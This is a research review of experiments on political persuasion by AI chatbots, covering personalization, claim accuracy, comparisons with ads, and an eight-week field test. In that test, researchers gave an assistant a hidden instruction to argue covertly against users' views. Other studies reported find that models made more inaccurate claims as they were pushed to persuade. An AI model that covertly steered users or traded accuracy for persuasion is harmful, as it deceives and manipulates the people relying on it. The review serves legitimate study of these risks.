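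The generic message, the tailored message and the direct conversation moved attitudes by similar amounts, about 2.5 to 4 points. Motivational interviewing was often the weakest approach and had no clear effect on immigration attitudes. Similar shifts appeared in participants' willingness to vote for a hypothetical candidate who held the position GPT-4 had argued for. Argyle and colleagues had expected the four approaches to get steadily more persuasive, from the generic message to motivational interviewing.

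Because the researchers could compare each person's answers before and after, they needed fewer people to get precise results. They calculate that they would probably have detected any difference between approaches larger than about 1.5 points. They could have missed a gain of 1 point, which would be a third of the effect of a message that moves people by 3 points.

GPT-4o, a newer model, summarized the main argument of every message in one sentence, and the summaries overlapped heavily across the four approaches. GPT-4 made much the same case to everybody, and the personal facts mostly changed how it presented that case. This may be why tailoring added so little, though it leaves open whether different arguments for different people would have worked better.

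Unlike the debate experiment, these experiments can't show whether a participant's personal details help a model that is talking with them, because the instructions for both kinds of conversation included those details.

### Debating GPT-4

For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) set up 600 short online debates with 900 Americans between December 2023 and April 2024. Participants gave their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. A website paired each participant at random with GPT-4 or another participant and drew one of 30 topics, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the debates, the opponent saw the participant's six answers. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to use these answers to choose more convincing arguments.

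Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5, then learned which side they had been randomly assigned to argue. They had four minutes to write an opening, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Afterwards they rated their agreement again, and the researchers checked whether they had moved toward their opponent's side.

In the main result, GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% (confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose 30 out of 100 people agree with their opponent after debating a person. The odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Raising them by 81.2% gives 0.78, or about 44 people out of 100. In this example, 14 more people in every 100 agree, with a confidence interval of 5 to 23 more.

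Salvi and colleagues also reported that when GPT-4 with personal data and a human debater were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. This is the same finding expressed as a probability instead of odds (1.812 divided by 2.812 is 0.644). It doesn't mean that GPT-4 won over 64.4% of the people it debated. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), gave nearly the same increase in odds, 81.7%, from 820 participants.

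The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to human opponents without it, so both the debater and the data differ. GPT-4 without personal data also did better than humans, with odds 21.9% higher, though the interval from −16.2% to 77.3% means this could be chance. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the gain from personalization. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.49, so the data raised the odds by about 49%. In the example above, GPT-4 would persuade 34 people out of 100 without the data and 44 with it.

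A gain of 10 people in 100 would be very valuable to a campaign, but it is much less certain than the headline figure makes it seem. Salvi and colleagues report that a difference this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time if the data had no effect, which implies a confidence interval from roughly 2% to 117%. The true gain could be close to zero or larger than the headline figure.

The experiment's measure of persuasion is also unusual. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, participants tended to move toward the side they had been arguing. People who have just spent ten minutes defending a position often come to like it more, so part of GPT-4's advantage may be that it kept them from talking themselves into their assigned side. Voters reading a leaflet or a text message are in a different situation because they aren't arguing an assigned side.

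### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. Simchon and colleagues, and Matz and colleagues in their climate experiments, compared messages that fit the reader with messages that didn't. That comparison can mislead, as the Oxford results on NATO show. Comparing the 81.2% from the debates with the −1.37 points from Oxford is also misleading, because only the debate figure includes the difference between GPT-4 and a human.

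Much of the remaining difference between studies comes from which outcome they measured. Studies that asked people to rate messages found an advantage for tailoring, while the two large experiments that measured attitudes before and after, or against a control group, did not. In Matz and colleagues' work, tailoring also affected ratings more than the amount of money people said they would give. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats rated persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes for this reason. It cites experiments on charity appeals in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing what they donated.

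Neither point explains the result from Salvi and colleagues, who measured attitudes and compared GPT-4 with and without personal data. Differences in topic are also a weak explanation. Their topics were on the whole less politically charged than immigration, and the advantage of GPT-4 with personal data over humans was clearest on topics where people had weak or moderate opinions. But the estimate for topics with strong opinions, 64.2% with an interval from −14.7% to 216.1%, is too imprecise to show that the advantage was smaller there. And tailoring made messages about sanctions against China less effective, though people are unlikely to hold stronger views on those sanctions than on many of the debate topics.

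Better data does not explain the debate result. GPT-4 had only six facts about each person in the debates, fewer than in many of the Oxford prompts and about half as many as Argyle and colleagues supplied. Matz and colleagues found in pretests that when ChatGPT received a fuller personality profile, it added traits one after another instead of combining them, so they gave it only the most distinctive trait.

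A more likely explanation is how the model used the data, which *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests may be why findings on personalization conflict. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the personal facts led GPT-4 to raise different issues with different people, since they found no meaningful difference in its writing style, but they call the mechanism an open question. If they are right, GPT-4 varied its arguments in the debates more than it did in the study by Argyle and colleagues, where everyone got much the same argument.

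A debate also gives a model more chances to use what it knows about a person. The model can drop an argument that isn't working and try one that suits the person better, which it can't do in a single 200-word message. But the direct conversations that Argyle and colleagues tested had more turns, used more personal data and still did no better than a single generic message. Perhaps the debate's fixed sides and time limits mattered. If so, the result is weaker evidence about ordinary chats with voters.

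The debates also had a much smaller sample than the Oxford experiment. Their key comparison is between 150 people who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal data and 150 who debated it when it did not. The Oxford experiment had about 5,500 people in its tailored group and 1,400 in its generic group. On a yes-or-no question, a comparison between two groups of 150 has a margin of error of about 11 points, although asking people before and after the debate reduces it. Small experiments that find an effect tend to overestimate it, because only a large estimate can be distinguished from chance variation. Chance could therefore plausibly explain much of the 49% gain, and only a larger repeat of the same debates could show whether it does.

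The closest attempt so far to repeat the debate experiment used written texts instead of debates. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read texts on ten topics on which opinions had shifted most in the debate experiment. GPT-4 tailored its texts to six facts much like those used in the debates, plus a personal value that participants described in their own words. People who read the tailored texts changed their attitudes no more than people who read neutral texts (a difference of −0.01 standard deviations). Dalmiere and colleagues write that they could not reproduce the earlier benefit of personalization.

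Their experiment doesn't rule out the benefit of personalization. It used fixed texts instead of debates, and no group read generic persuasive messages from GPT-4, so the researchers could not measure what personalization added. GPT-4 also had no effect, which is odd because other teams had found its messages persuasive with or without tailoring. The experiment could detect persuasion, because a much smaller open-weight model that the researchers had trained on persuasive arguments moved attitudes about three times as much as GPT-4 did. Every model received the same kind of personal data, so the data does not explain that difference.

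Pooling the published studies doesn't help yet. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between language models and human persuaders, at 0.02 standard deviations. Only one of their 12 estimates involved personalization, and it came from the debates. For now, supporters of tailoring have a good argument about how little of its potential these experiments tested. Teeny told Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion* that AI allows "the industrialization of influence", with messages as precisely fitted as those of a salesperson who knows everything about the customer. None of the five teams gave a model anything close to that much information about a voter. Much larger chatbot experiments in 2025 found small gains from personalization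 at most, and researchers have since taken the question to live advertising on Meta's platforms in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*

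## The large chatbot experiments of 2025: policy issues and candidates

The debates with GPT-4 did not settle whether a chatbot is more persuasive when it knows something about the person it is talking to. Two studies published in December 2025 tested this with newer models and many more people, one on policy issues in Britain and the other on candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. They share two authors, Hause Lin and David Rand, so they are not fully independent. In both, short conversations changed people's opinions, and personal data added little to the effect. Much of the persuasion came from factual claims, a sizable share of which were wrong.

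### 707 policy positions and 19 models

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes three survey experiments with 76,977 British adults, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The 19 models ranged from an open-weight model small enough for a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, among the most capable available in early 2025. The models argued for 707 policy positions, balanced between left and right.

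Participants rated their agreement with three statements about an issue on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in their own words. A model then argued for an assigned position over two to ten turns, and the participants rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. On average, people who talked with the model ended up 9.4 points closer to its position than the control group did.

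Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 points and GPT-4.5's by 6.9. Conversations moved opinion by 2.9 points more than the message with GPT-4o and 3.6 points more with GPT-4.5. Argyle and colleagues, by contrast, found GPT-4 no more persuasive in conversation than in a single message. Their experiments were smaller, but by their own calculation they would probably have detected a 3-point difference, so the newer models or the different issues are a better explanation for the conflict than sample size.

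One month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. If the same share of a 9-point shift lasted, between 3 and 4 points would remain. A single conversation can't show what repeated contact would do, especially if the other side has chatbots too. The field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) suggests that repetition outside a survey may achieve much less.

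Participants earned their fee after two turns, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. They evidently didn't mind talking about politics with a chatbot, though they had also set aside time for a study. Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted the sample to match the British population by age, sex and education, and got nearly the same results. They argue that even if the size of the effects doesn't carry over to other settings, the comparisons between models and methods should. This is a reasonable defense of their estimate of the gain from personalization, which is one of those comparisons, but it doesn't show that a campaign's chatbot would achieve the same 9.4-point effect.

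### How much each method added

The experiments varied the model's size, its training, its instructions and its access to personal data. The table shows how many points each change added on the same 0 to 100 scale.

| Change | Effect without the change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies, open-weight models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
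| Instructing the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Giving the model personal data | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The estimated gain from scale comes from a line fitted to the results for 17 models. To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave a set of open-weight models the same conversational training. Among these, a tenfold increase in computing power added 1.8 points. Among models that companies had trained with their own methods, the estimate was only 0.3 points, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 1.9. Grok-3 used the most computing power, by outside estimates, but was less persuasive than GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o.

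The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, so the 3.5-point difference between them probably comes from how OpenAI trained the model after its initial training on text, though the researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed. By comparison, the line predicts that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points.

They also tried two ways of training models specifically to persuade. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no clear effect. The other method used a reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method raised the persuasiveness of a small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as the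 August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign with a modest budget could do the same without help or permission from a model provider.

The researchers compared eight prompts, including a basic one with only the instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The prompt to use facts and evidence did best, and the runner-up beat the basic prompt by 1.4 points. The prompts that did worse than the basic one included two for adapting to the listener, either by appealing to the person's moral values or by drawing out their views before arguing. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people may be good at these techniques even if the models were not.

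Personal data added 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), the most precise estimate so far of the gain from personalization. The gain is above zero, which the experiments with written messages could not show, but it raised the effect of a conversation by only about 5%. No personalization method added more than 1 point. The paper ranks personalization below training for persuasion, which is clearly right for open-weight models. For commercial models, however, selecting the most persuasive replies added only 0.6 points, similar to the gain from personalization.

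### Why facts persuaded, and why accuracy fell

To find out why some chatbots were more persuasive than others, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the factual claims in more than 91,000 conversations, which came to 466,769. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim per conversation was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. The effect of using personal data was therefore about the same size as the increase associated with one or two more claims.

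When told to use evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. The number of claims explains an estimated 44% of the differences in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75% for commercial models.

Their explanation is that people move toward new information, largely regardless of their party or starting opinion. Most people have heard only a few arguments about, say, rail ownership, and a chatbot can supply a dozen more in nine minutes. The researchers inferred that chatbots could surpass even the best human persuaders, who can't recall facts that quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested this by comparing AI with competitive debaters, including four world champions, and found the AI more persuasive.

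The evidence for the explanation is good but indirect, because the researchers randomly assigned the prompts, not the number of claims. A prompt that asks for evidence may also make a chatbot sound more authoritative, and people may respond to that.

A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated the accuracy of every claim from 0 to 100. Its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. But the changes that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate:

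| Change | Accurate claims before | Accurate claims after |
|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o, instructed to use evidence | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, instructed to use evidence (second experiment) | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, instructed to use evidence (third experiment) | 82% | 72% |

The share of claims that were accurate was also about 12.5 percentage points lower for the newer GPT-4o than for the older one. Selecting the most persuasive replies from open-weight models lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

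False claims do not seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Conditions with more false claims were also no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. Rand told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". More likely, a model pressed for more and more evidence runs out of solid facts and starts using doubtful ones.

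If so, a campaign could get most of the benefit honestly by checking claims before the chatbot makes them, though that is hard in a live conversation. A campaign that looked only at persuasion would have no reason to try. The researchers estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training, prompt and use of personal data. Such a chatbot would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who began by disagreeing. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, which is roughly seven inaccurate claims per voter, compared with about one in an average conversation.

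### Candidates in three countries

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with chatbots that argued for candidates. In the US experiment, 2,306 people each exchanged three rounds of messages, over about eight minutes, with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the chatbot had instructions to stay respectful and factual. Similar experiments followed before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

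Participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 for one candidate to 100 for the other and said whom they would vote for if the election were that day. The table compares people who talked with opposing chatbots. For Canada and Poland, it includes only people who used the standard version of the chatbot, about 770 and 520 respectively.

| Election | Gap in preference, in points | Gain in stated vote for the candidate on the left, in percentage points | Gain in stated vote for the candidate on the right, in percentage points |
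|---|---|---|---|
| United States: Harris and Trump | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Canada: Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre | 10.0 | 8.4 | 9.8 |
| Poland: Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki (first round) | 9.9 | 9.5 | 6.3 |

These figures are about twice the effect of a single chatbot, because they add together the effects of two chatbots that argued for opposing candidates. On average, each chatbot moved preferences by about 1.4 points in the US and 5 points in Canada and Poland. Support for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points among people who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot, and support for Trump rose by 1.4 percentage points among those who talked with the pro-Trump one.

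The effect in the US chatbot experiment was still larger than that of a typical ad. In earlier survey experiments, ads moved vote choice in presidential races by 0.7 or 0.8 percentage points. The comparison isn't exact, because the ad experiments had a control group and the chatbot experiment did not, and an ad takes far less of a voter's time.

The effects may have been smaller in the US because more Americans had already made up their minds. A statistical model based mostly on people's earlier preferences explained 94% of the variation in their later answers in the US, but only 79% in Canada and Poland. This fits Kalla and Broockman's argument that late messages have little effect in a general election where voters already know the candidates and parties.

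An experiment on a Massachusetts ballot question about legalizing psychedelic drugs supports the same conclusion. Among 193 people without strong views, those who talked with a chatbot that argued for legalization were 22.7 points more supportive afterward than those whose chatbot argued against it. The chatbot arguing for legalization also raised support among 99 strong opponents by 14.8 points compared with a control group. These groups are small, but even the low ends of the confidence intervals, 17 and 6 points, exceed the effect on preferences in the US presidential race.

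All these votes are what people said they would do. Lin and colleagues also measured turnout by asking people how likely they were to vote. In the US, talking with a chatbot that supported their candidate raised people's estimates by about 2 points compared with talking with one that supported the opponent. In Canada, there was no clear effect. People often overstate their intention to vote, so a shift in stated turnout is weak evidence of extra votes.

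### How long the effects on candidates lasted

Lin and colleagues contacted the US participants again more than a month later, and 84% responded. They report that about a third of the effect on candidate preference had lasted. To calculate this, they compared how far each person's answer had shifted from the original immediately after the conversation and at the follow-up. They defend this method with simulations in which it detected lasting effects far more often than a simple comparison of groups did.

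But the method loses some of the protection of random assignment. Some people may have changed their answers because eight minutes of thinking about the election helped them decide, and they may have stuck with that decision whatever the chatbot said. The simple comparison doesn't have this problem, and on candidate preference it found an effect 26% as large as the original, which could be due to chance.

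The pro-Harris chatbot's advantage in stated votes for Harris was 3.0 percentage points at follow-up, nearly the same as immediately after the conversation, but the pro-Trump chatbot's advantage in stated votes for Trump had fallen to 0.04 points. The British experiments are better evidence that some effect on policy opinions lasts a month. It remains unclear whether effects on support for candidates last that long.

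### Knowing that the chatbot wants to persuade

Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the results may not hold in a real campaign. Knowing this could have made them more guarded, or more inclined to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted. A wish to please the researchers can't easily explain why some versions of the chatbot were much more persuasive than others, since all participants had the same reason to please them.

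Disclosing that the persuader is an AI may matter less than disclosing whose side it is on. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that AI conversations weakened such beliefs even when people thought they were talking to a human. By contrast, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a chatbot was less persuasive when people thought it was biased. That experiment was about economic misconceptions, but it suggests that a chatbot speaking openly for a party would be less persuasive than one in a university study.

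### Removing the facts and the personal data

In Canada and Poland, some participants talked with a chatbot instructed to avoid facts and evidence. This cut the gap in preference from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. In Poland, the pro-Nawrocki chatbot also moved Nawrocki's supporters 3.3 points toward his opponent.

Another group in Poland talked with a chatbot that did not personalize its arguments. In this group, the gap was 1.6 points smaller (8.4 instead of 9.9). The confidence interval for the gain from personalization runs from −2.9 to 6.0 points, so personalization could have reduced the effect or accounted for more than half of it. The best estimate is small, as in Britain, but this experiment had far too few participants to confirm that the gain is small.

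The experiment's other outcomes don't show clearly whether personalization helped. Removing it made no clear difference to stated votes. Removing it also weakened the pro-Trzaskowski chatbot's effect on how likely his supporters were to vote, but the estimate for Nawrocki's supporters was in the opposite direction. Random variation would explain this better than a real benefit for only one candidate.

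### Accuracy on the left and the right

An AI model from the search company Perplexity scored the chatbots' statements from 0 to 100 for accuracy. Most scored high, but statements supporting the right-leaning candidate were less accurate in all three countries. The difference was 22.5 points in the US, 6.3 in Poland and 2.9 in Canada for chatbots that ran on OpenAI's model. In the Massachusetts experiment, accuracy was about the same for both sides of the question.

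Lin and colleagues then gave 12 other models the opening messages of 400 US participants and scored their first replies. Every model's pro-Trump replies were less accurate, by an average of 49 points. This figure overstates the problem in a full conversation, because first replies were the least accurate and the pro-Trump chatbot became more accurate over time. Vargiu and Nai suggest that political persuasion by AI can exploit imbalances in what the models "know".

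The scores also depend on what the checker counts as inaccurate. It gave 0 out of 100 to both a passage praising Trump's integrity and one praising Harris's transparency, partly for bias. A pro-Trump passage on school choice scored 20, largely because it left out criticisms of the policy. The scores therefore reflect both false statements and one-sidedness, which is expected in campaign messages.

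The researchers had good evidence that the checker was not simply partisan. Its ratings of 207 news articles agreed with professional fact-checkers' ratings better than the professionals agreed with each other. A panel of 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans also tended to agree with its verdicts on all 80 chatbot statements they reviewed. The direction of the US gap is therefore fairly secure, but its size is less certain.

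In the Canadian data, chatbots told to avoid facts were less persuasive and also scored 4.7 points lower on accuracy. A campaign therefore can't make its chatbot truthful just by removing statistics. In the British experiments, persuasion came at the expense of accuracy when researchers pushed models to produce more claims or more persuasive replies, but this trade-off doesn't necessarily apply to every persuasive chatbot.

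### Chatbots against real campaign ads

Neither study compared chatbots directly with what campaigns already do. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) made that comparison in two experiments. Kalla had earlier worked on the canvassing experiments that found almost no persuasion in general elections.

In August 2025, 12,988 people recruited through Prolific took part in the first experiment. In the immigration part, some watched a 30-to-60-second video ad for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition, some talked with a chatbot that argued for the same policy, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The ad raised the share who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3.

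The chatbots that argued against raising the minimum wage to $15 an hour increased opposition by 13.6 percentage points. A technical fault replaced the ad with a blank page, so the researchers compared the chatbots' effect with the ad's effect in an earlier study, which was 5.9 points after adjusting for differences between the samples. Because this comparison relies on an earlier study, the immigration result is the stronger evidence.

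These effects look larger than those in Britain partly because the researchers counted how many people supported a position. Someone who moved from neutral to slight agreement counted as fully converted, even though this would be a small change on a 0-to-100 scale.

The comparison with ads also favors the chatbots because they used more words. The median conversation included 614 words from the chatbot, several times what fits in a one-minute ad. The experiment shows that a chatbot persuades more per participant, but not that it persuades more per minute of attention. People will watch a short ad while waiting for something else, but they may not start such a conversation unprompted, which matters a great deal to a campaign.

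In November 2025, the researchers tested newer models on 6,157 people. This time each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. The table gives the average shift in each experiment, in percentage points.

| Provider | First experiment: immigration | First experiment: minimum wage | Second experiment: both issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5) | 22.4 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
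| Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash, then Gemini 3) | 20.9 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, then GPT-5) | 19.0 | 11.7 | 15.6 |
| xAI (Grok 4 both times) | 18.8 | 12.7 | 11.8 |

Claude came first in every column, and Grok came last in two of the three. The order in between is unreliable because the differences were small and varied between experiments. Providers' safeguards did not restrain the models. In the second experiment, the researchers found only one conversation in which Claude declined to argue for its assigned side.

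The prompt mattered as much as the provider. Chen, Kalla and Le compared a plain instruction to persuade with the British study's prompt, which told models to rely on facts and evidence. Overall, the British prompt was no more persuasive. In the second experiment, it raised Claude's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points and Grok's from 10.4 to 13.7, but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. GPT-5 was the most persuasive model tested with the plain prompt, although Claude led the overall ranking.

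The researchers offer two possible reasons why their results differ from those of the earlier studies. One is that Lin and colleagues tested the importance of facts by forbidding the chatbots to use them, which might have made the chatbots worse in other ways. This could explain the conflict with the candidate experiments but not with the British ones, which used the same prompt as the new study. The other is that the studies used different models, which could explain both conflicts. The prompt helped GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 in the British experiments but hurt GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 in the new study.

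To look for other explanations, Chen, Kalla and Le had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Citing sources and numbers had almost no relationship with how much people's views changed. Suggesting an action, such as calling a representative or signing a petition, had the strongest relationship, and GPT-5 did this most often when given the plain prompt. But the suggestions may not have caused the persuasion, because a chatbot may suggest a petition when the person already seems convinced. Vargiu and Nai report that in the candidate experiments, explicit calls to vote were less persuasive than facts.

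Both large 2025 studies provide strong evidence that facts made the models they tested more persuasive. But Chen, Kalla and Le show that asking for more facts does not work for every model. A campaign would have to test its own prompts on each new model, because instructions that worked best on an earlier one could halve the new one's effect.

The chatbots were also more persuasive when they argued for the more liberal position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opponents of the two policies 26.2 points toward support, and supporters 11.8 points toward opposition. The two groups held different views to begin with, so the conservatives in the sample may simply have been easier to move on these two issues.

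### What "personalized" meant, and whether richer data could help

Two of the three studies tested what personal data adds (Chen, Kalla and Le's did not), but they meant somewhat different things by personalization. In their first British experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model each participant's initial rating of the issue and written explanation of that rating. In the later ones, they added nine facts: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion and how important the issue was to the person. They used this data to train models and to help the reward model choose replies. Lin and colleagues' chatbots tailored their arguments to participants' stated political preferences, such as the policy issue they cared about most.

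This is fairly detailed data by a campaign's standards. A voter file may contain someone's age and party, but it rarely includes a paragraph explaining their opinion. If that paragraph adds less than half a point, a list of magazine subscriptions is unlikely to add more.

The chatbots in the comparison group had no data about a person in advance, but they could still read and respond to that person's replies. The British estimate therefore measures the extra gain from having data before the conversation starts. It does not show that adapting to a person is useless. Such data could help more in a single message, where the voter cannot reply, but the earlier experiments with written messages found no clear gain there either.

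Hackenburg and colleagues interpret the small gain they found as support for the theory that people mostly respond to arguments in similar ways, as viewers did to campaign ads in 2016. If that is right, even a perfect profile would add little.

Their design leaves some room for doubt. The reward model could choose only among replies that a chatbot had written under one prompt, so it could not give one person statistics and another a story. Personal data might be most useful for making that kind of choice. A model may also need many more than 56,283 conversations to learn which arguments suit which people. None of these experiments gave a model months of someone's messages or browsing history.

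Richer data could therefore raise the gain above half a point, but the gain would have to be about five times as large to match what the British researchers got from a one-paragraph instruction to use evidence.

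## Persuasion outside the survey: exposure, cost and field tests

Researchers paid nearly everyone in the chatbot experiments to talk with the chatbot. A campaign has to get voters to start a conversation, and most will ignore the invitation. The votes it gains are roughly the number of people it contacts, times the share who engage, times the effect on those who do. Suppose a campaign sends 100,000 texts, 2% of recipients get into a conversation, and the conversation raises support for the candidate by 5 percentage points. The campaign would have 2,000 conversations and gain 100 votes.

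Survey experiments measure only the last of those three numbers, which may be the least important. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (Tappin, 2025) points out that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average.

### Eight weeks with a steered assistant

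Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, they built an assistant much like ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups:

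- The covert group (1,422 people) got an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.
- The control group (1,106 people) kept the ordinary assistant.
- The open-conversation group (632 people) also kept the ordinary assistant, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that plainly argued against their view.

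A universal basic income is a regular cash payment from the government to everyone, without conditions. The researchers chose it because they wanted a topic on which people would be easy to persuade. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians in both parties have backed similar ideas, and it's relevant to everyday questions about jobs, money and automation. AI companies also have an evident interest in the policy, since some people in the industry see it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

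The hidden instruction limited the assistant to one brief mention per conversation, with a sentence or two of argument. The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to see at least one mention, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story to the assistant's daily digest and suggested economic questions on its home page for all three groups. By the end of the eight weeks, 60% of the covert group had seen a mention. The rest had seen none, although the study paid them for each week in which they held ten conversations.

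| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift on a policy of $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| Confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert campaign. On the policy item, the covert effect could easily be zero.

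The timing of the survey favored the open conversation, because people answered right after it, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old. Velez and colleagues had planned a later survey to see how long both effects lasted, but dropped it because the covert effect was so small. In the British chatbot experiments, around 40% of the effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect faded as much, it would still be about 0.14 standard deviations, four times the covert effect.

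### Why the covert arguments did so little

Lack of exposure is only part of the explanation. Among people with whom the assistant had argued its assigned side, the researchers estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The third of participants who had most often discussed subjects that gave the assistant an opening had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third who had done so least, but they were no more persuaded.

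The same two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, were able to persuade people in a separate survey experiment. They argued openly about basic income and moved attitudes by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations, respectively.

Secrecy does not seem to be the obstacle either. Before the main experiment, the researchers gave the assistant a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, and paid participants to discuss social media with it. These conversations moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced version of the assistant. The effect was 0.10 three weeks later. By the ninth week after the instruction ended, it had shrunk to 0.03, which could be chance.

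The most likely explanation is that a passing remark persuades much less than a conversation about the subject. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences naming basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in a typical open one. This fits the British finding that chatbots persuade by supplying a lot of information, which an assistant can't do in an aside while helping someone plan a budget.

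A company could tell its assistant to persuade more forcefully, but users might notice. Even with this restrained instruction, the covert group rated the assistant as slightly more biased than the control group did, and was slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Each difference was a little over 0.1 standard deviations. The covert group didn't use the assistant less during the experiment.

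### What carries over to a campaign

The experiment tests what a company could achieve by steering its own assistant, not what a campaign could achieve by contacting voters, so the figure of 0.034 doesn't apply to a campaign's text messages. Once a voter has engaged with a campaign's chatbot, the open conversation is the closer comparison, because the chatbot talks about the election from the start.

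The difficulty of recruiting people does carry over to campaigns. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters, and 4,423 enrolled, or about one in 1,100, even though the researchers paid participants. The researchers asked for months of participation, so a campaign that wants a five-minute chat should do better, but it won't have a university's name behind it.

Campaigns also can't count on voters to raise politics themselves. In the eight weeks to the end of September 2026, only 0.74% of conversations on the platform were about the upcoming midterm elections. The people who bring up politics are probably the most engaged, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

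An AI company, by contrast, already has the audience. If 10 million voters used a steered assistant and the 1-point effect were real, the effect would amount to 100,000 people. Velez and colleagues accept that an effect of this size could matter in a close election, though they expect a smaller effect on a more polarized issue. They also note that outsiders could detect the steering by auditing the assistant's answers.

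The experiment can't show whether personal data made the assistant more persuasive, because participants in all three groups could import a file of instructions and preferences from the assistant they had used before. These files gave the new assistant a fair amount of information about some participants.

### Personalized ads on Meta's platforms

Personal data might still help at an earlier step, if people are more likely to engage with a message written for someone like them. *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (El Fraihi et al., 2026) tested this with live ads on Meta's platforms in Britain. The ads promoted a travel article from the *Guardian*, so the result applies to politics only by analogy.

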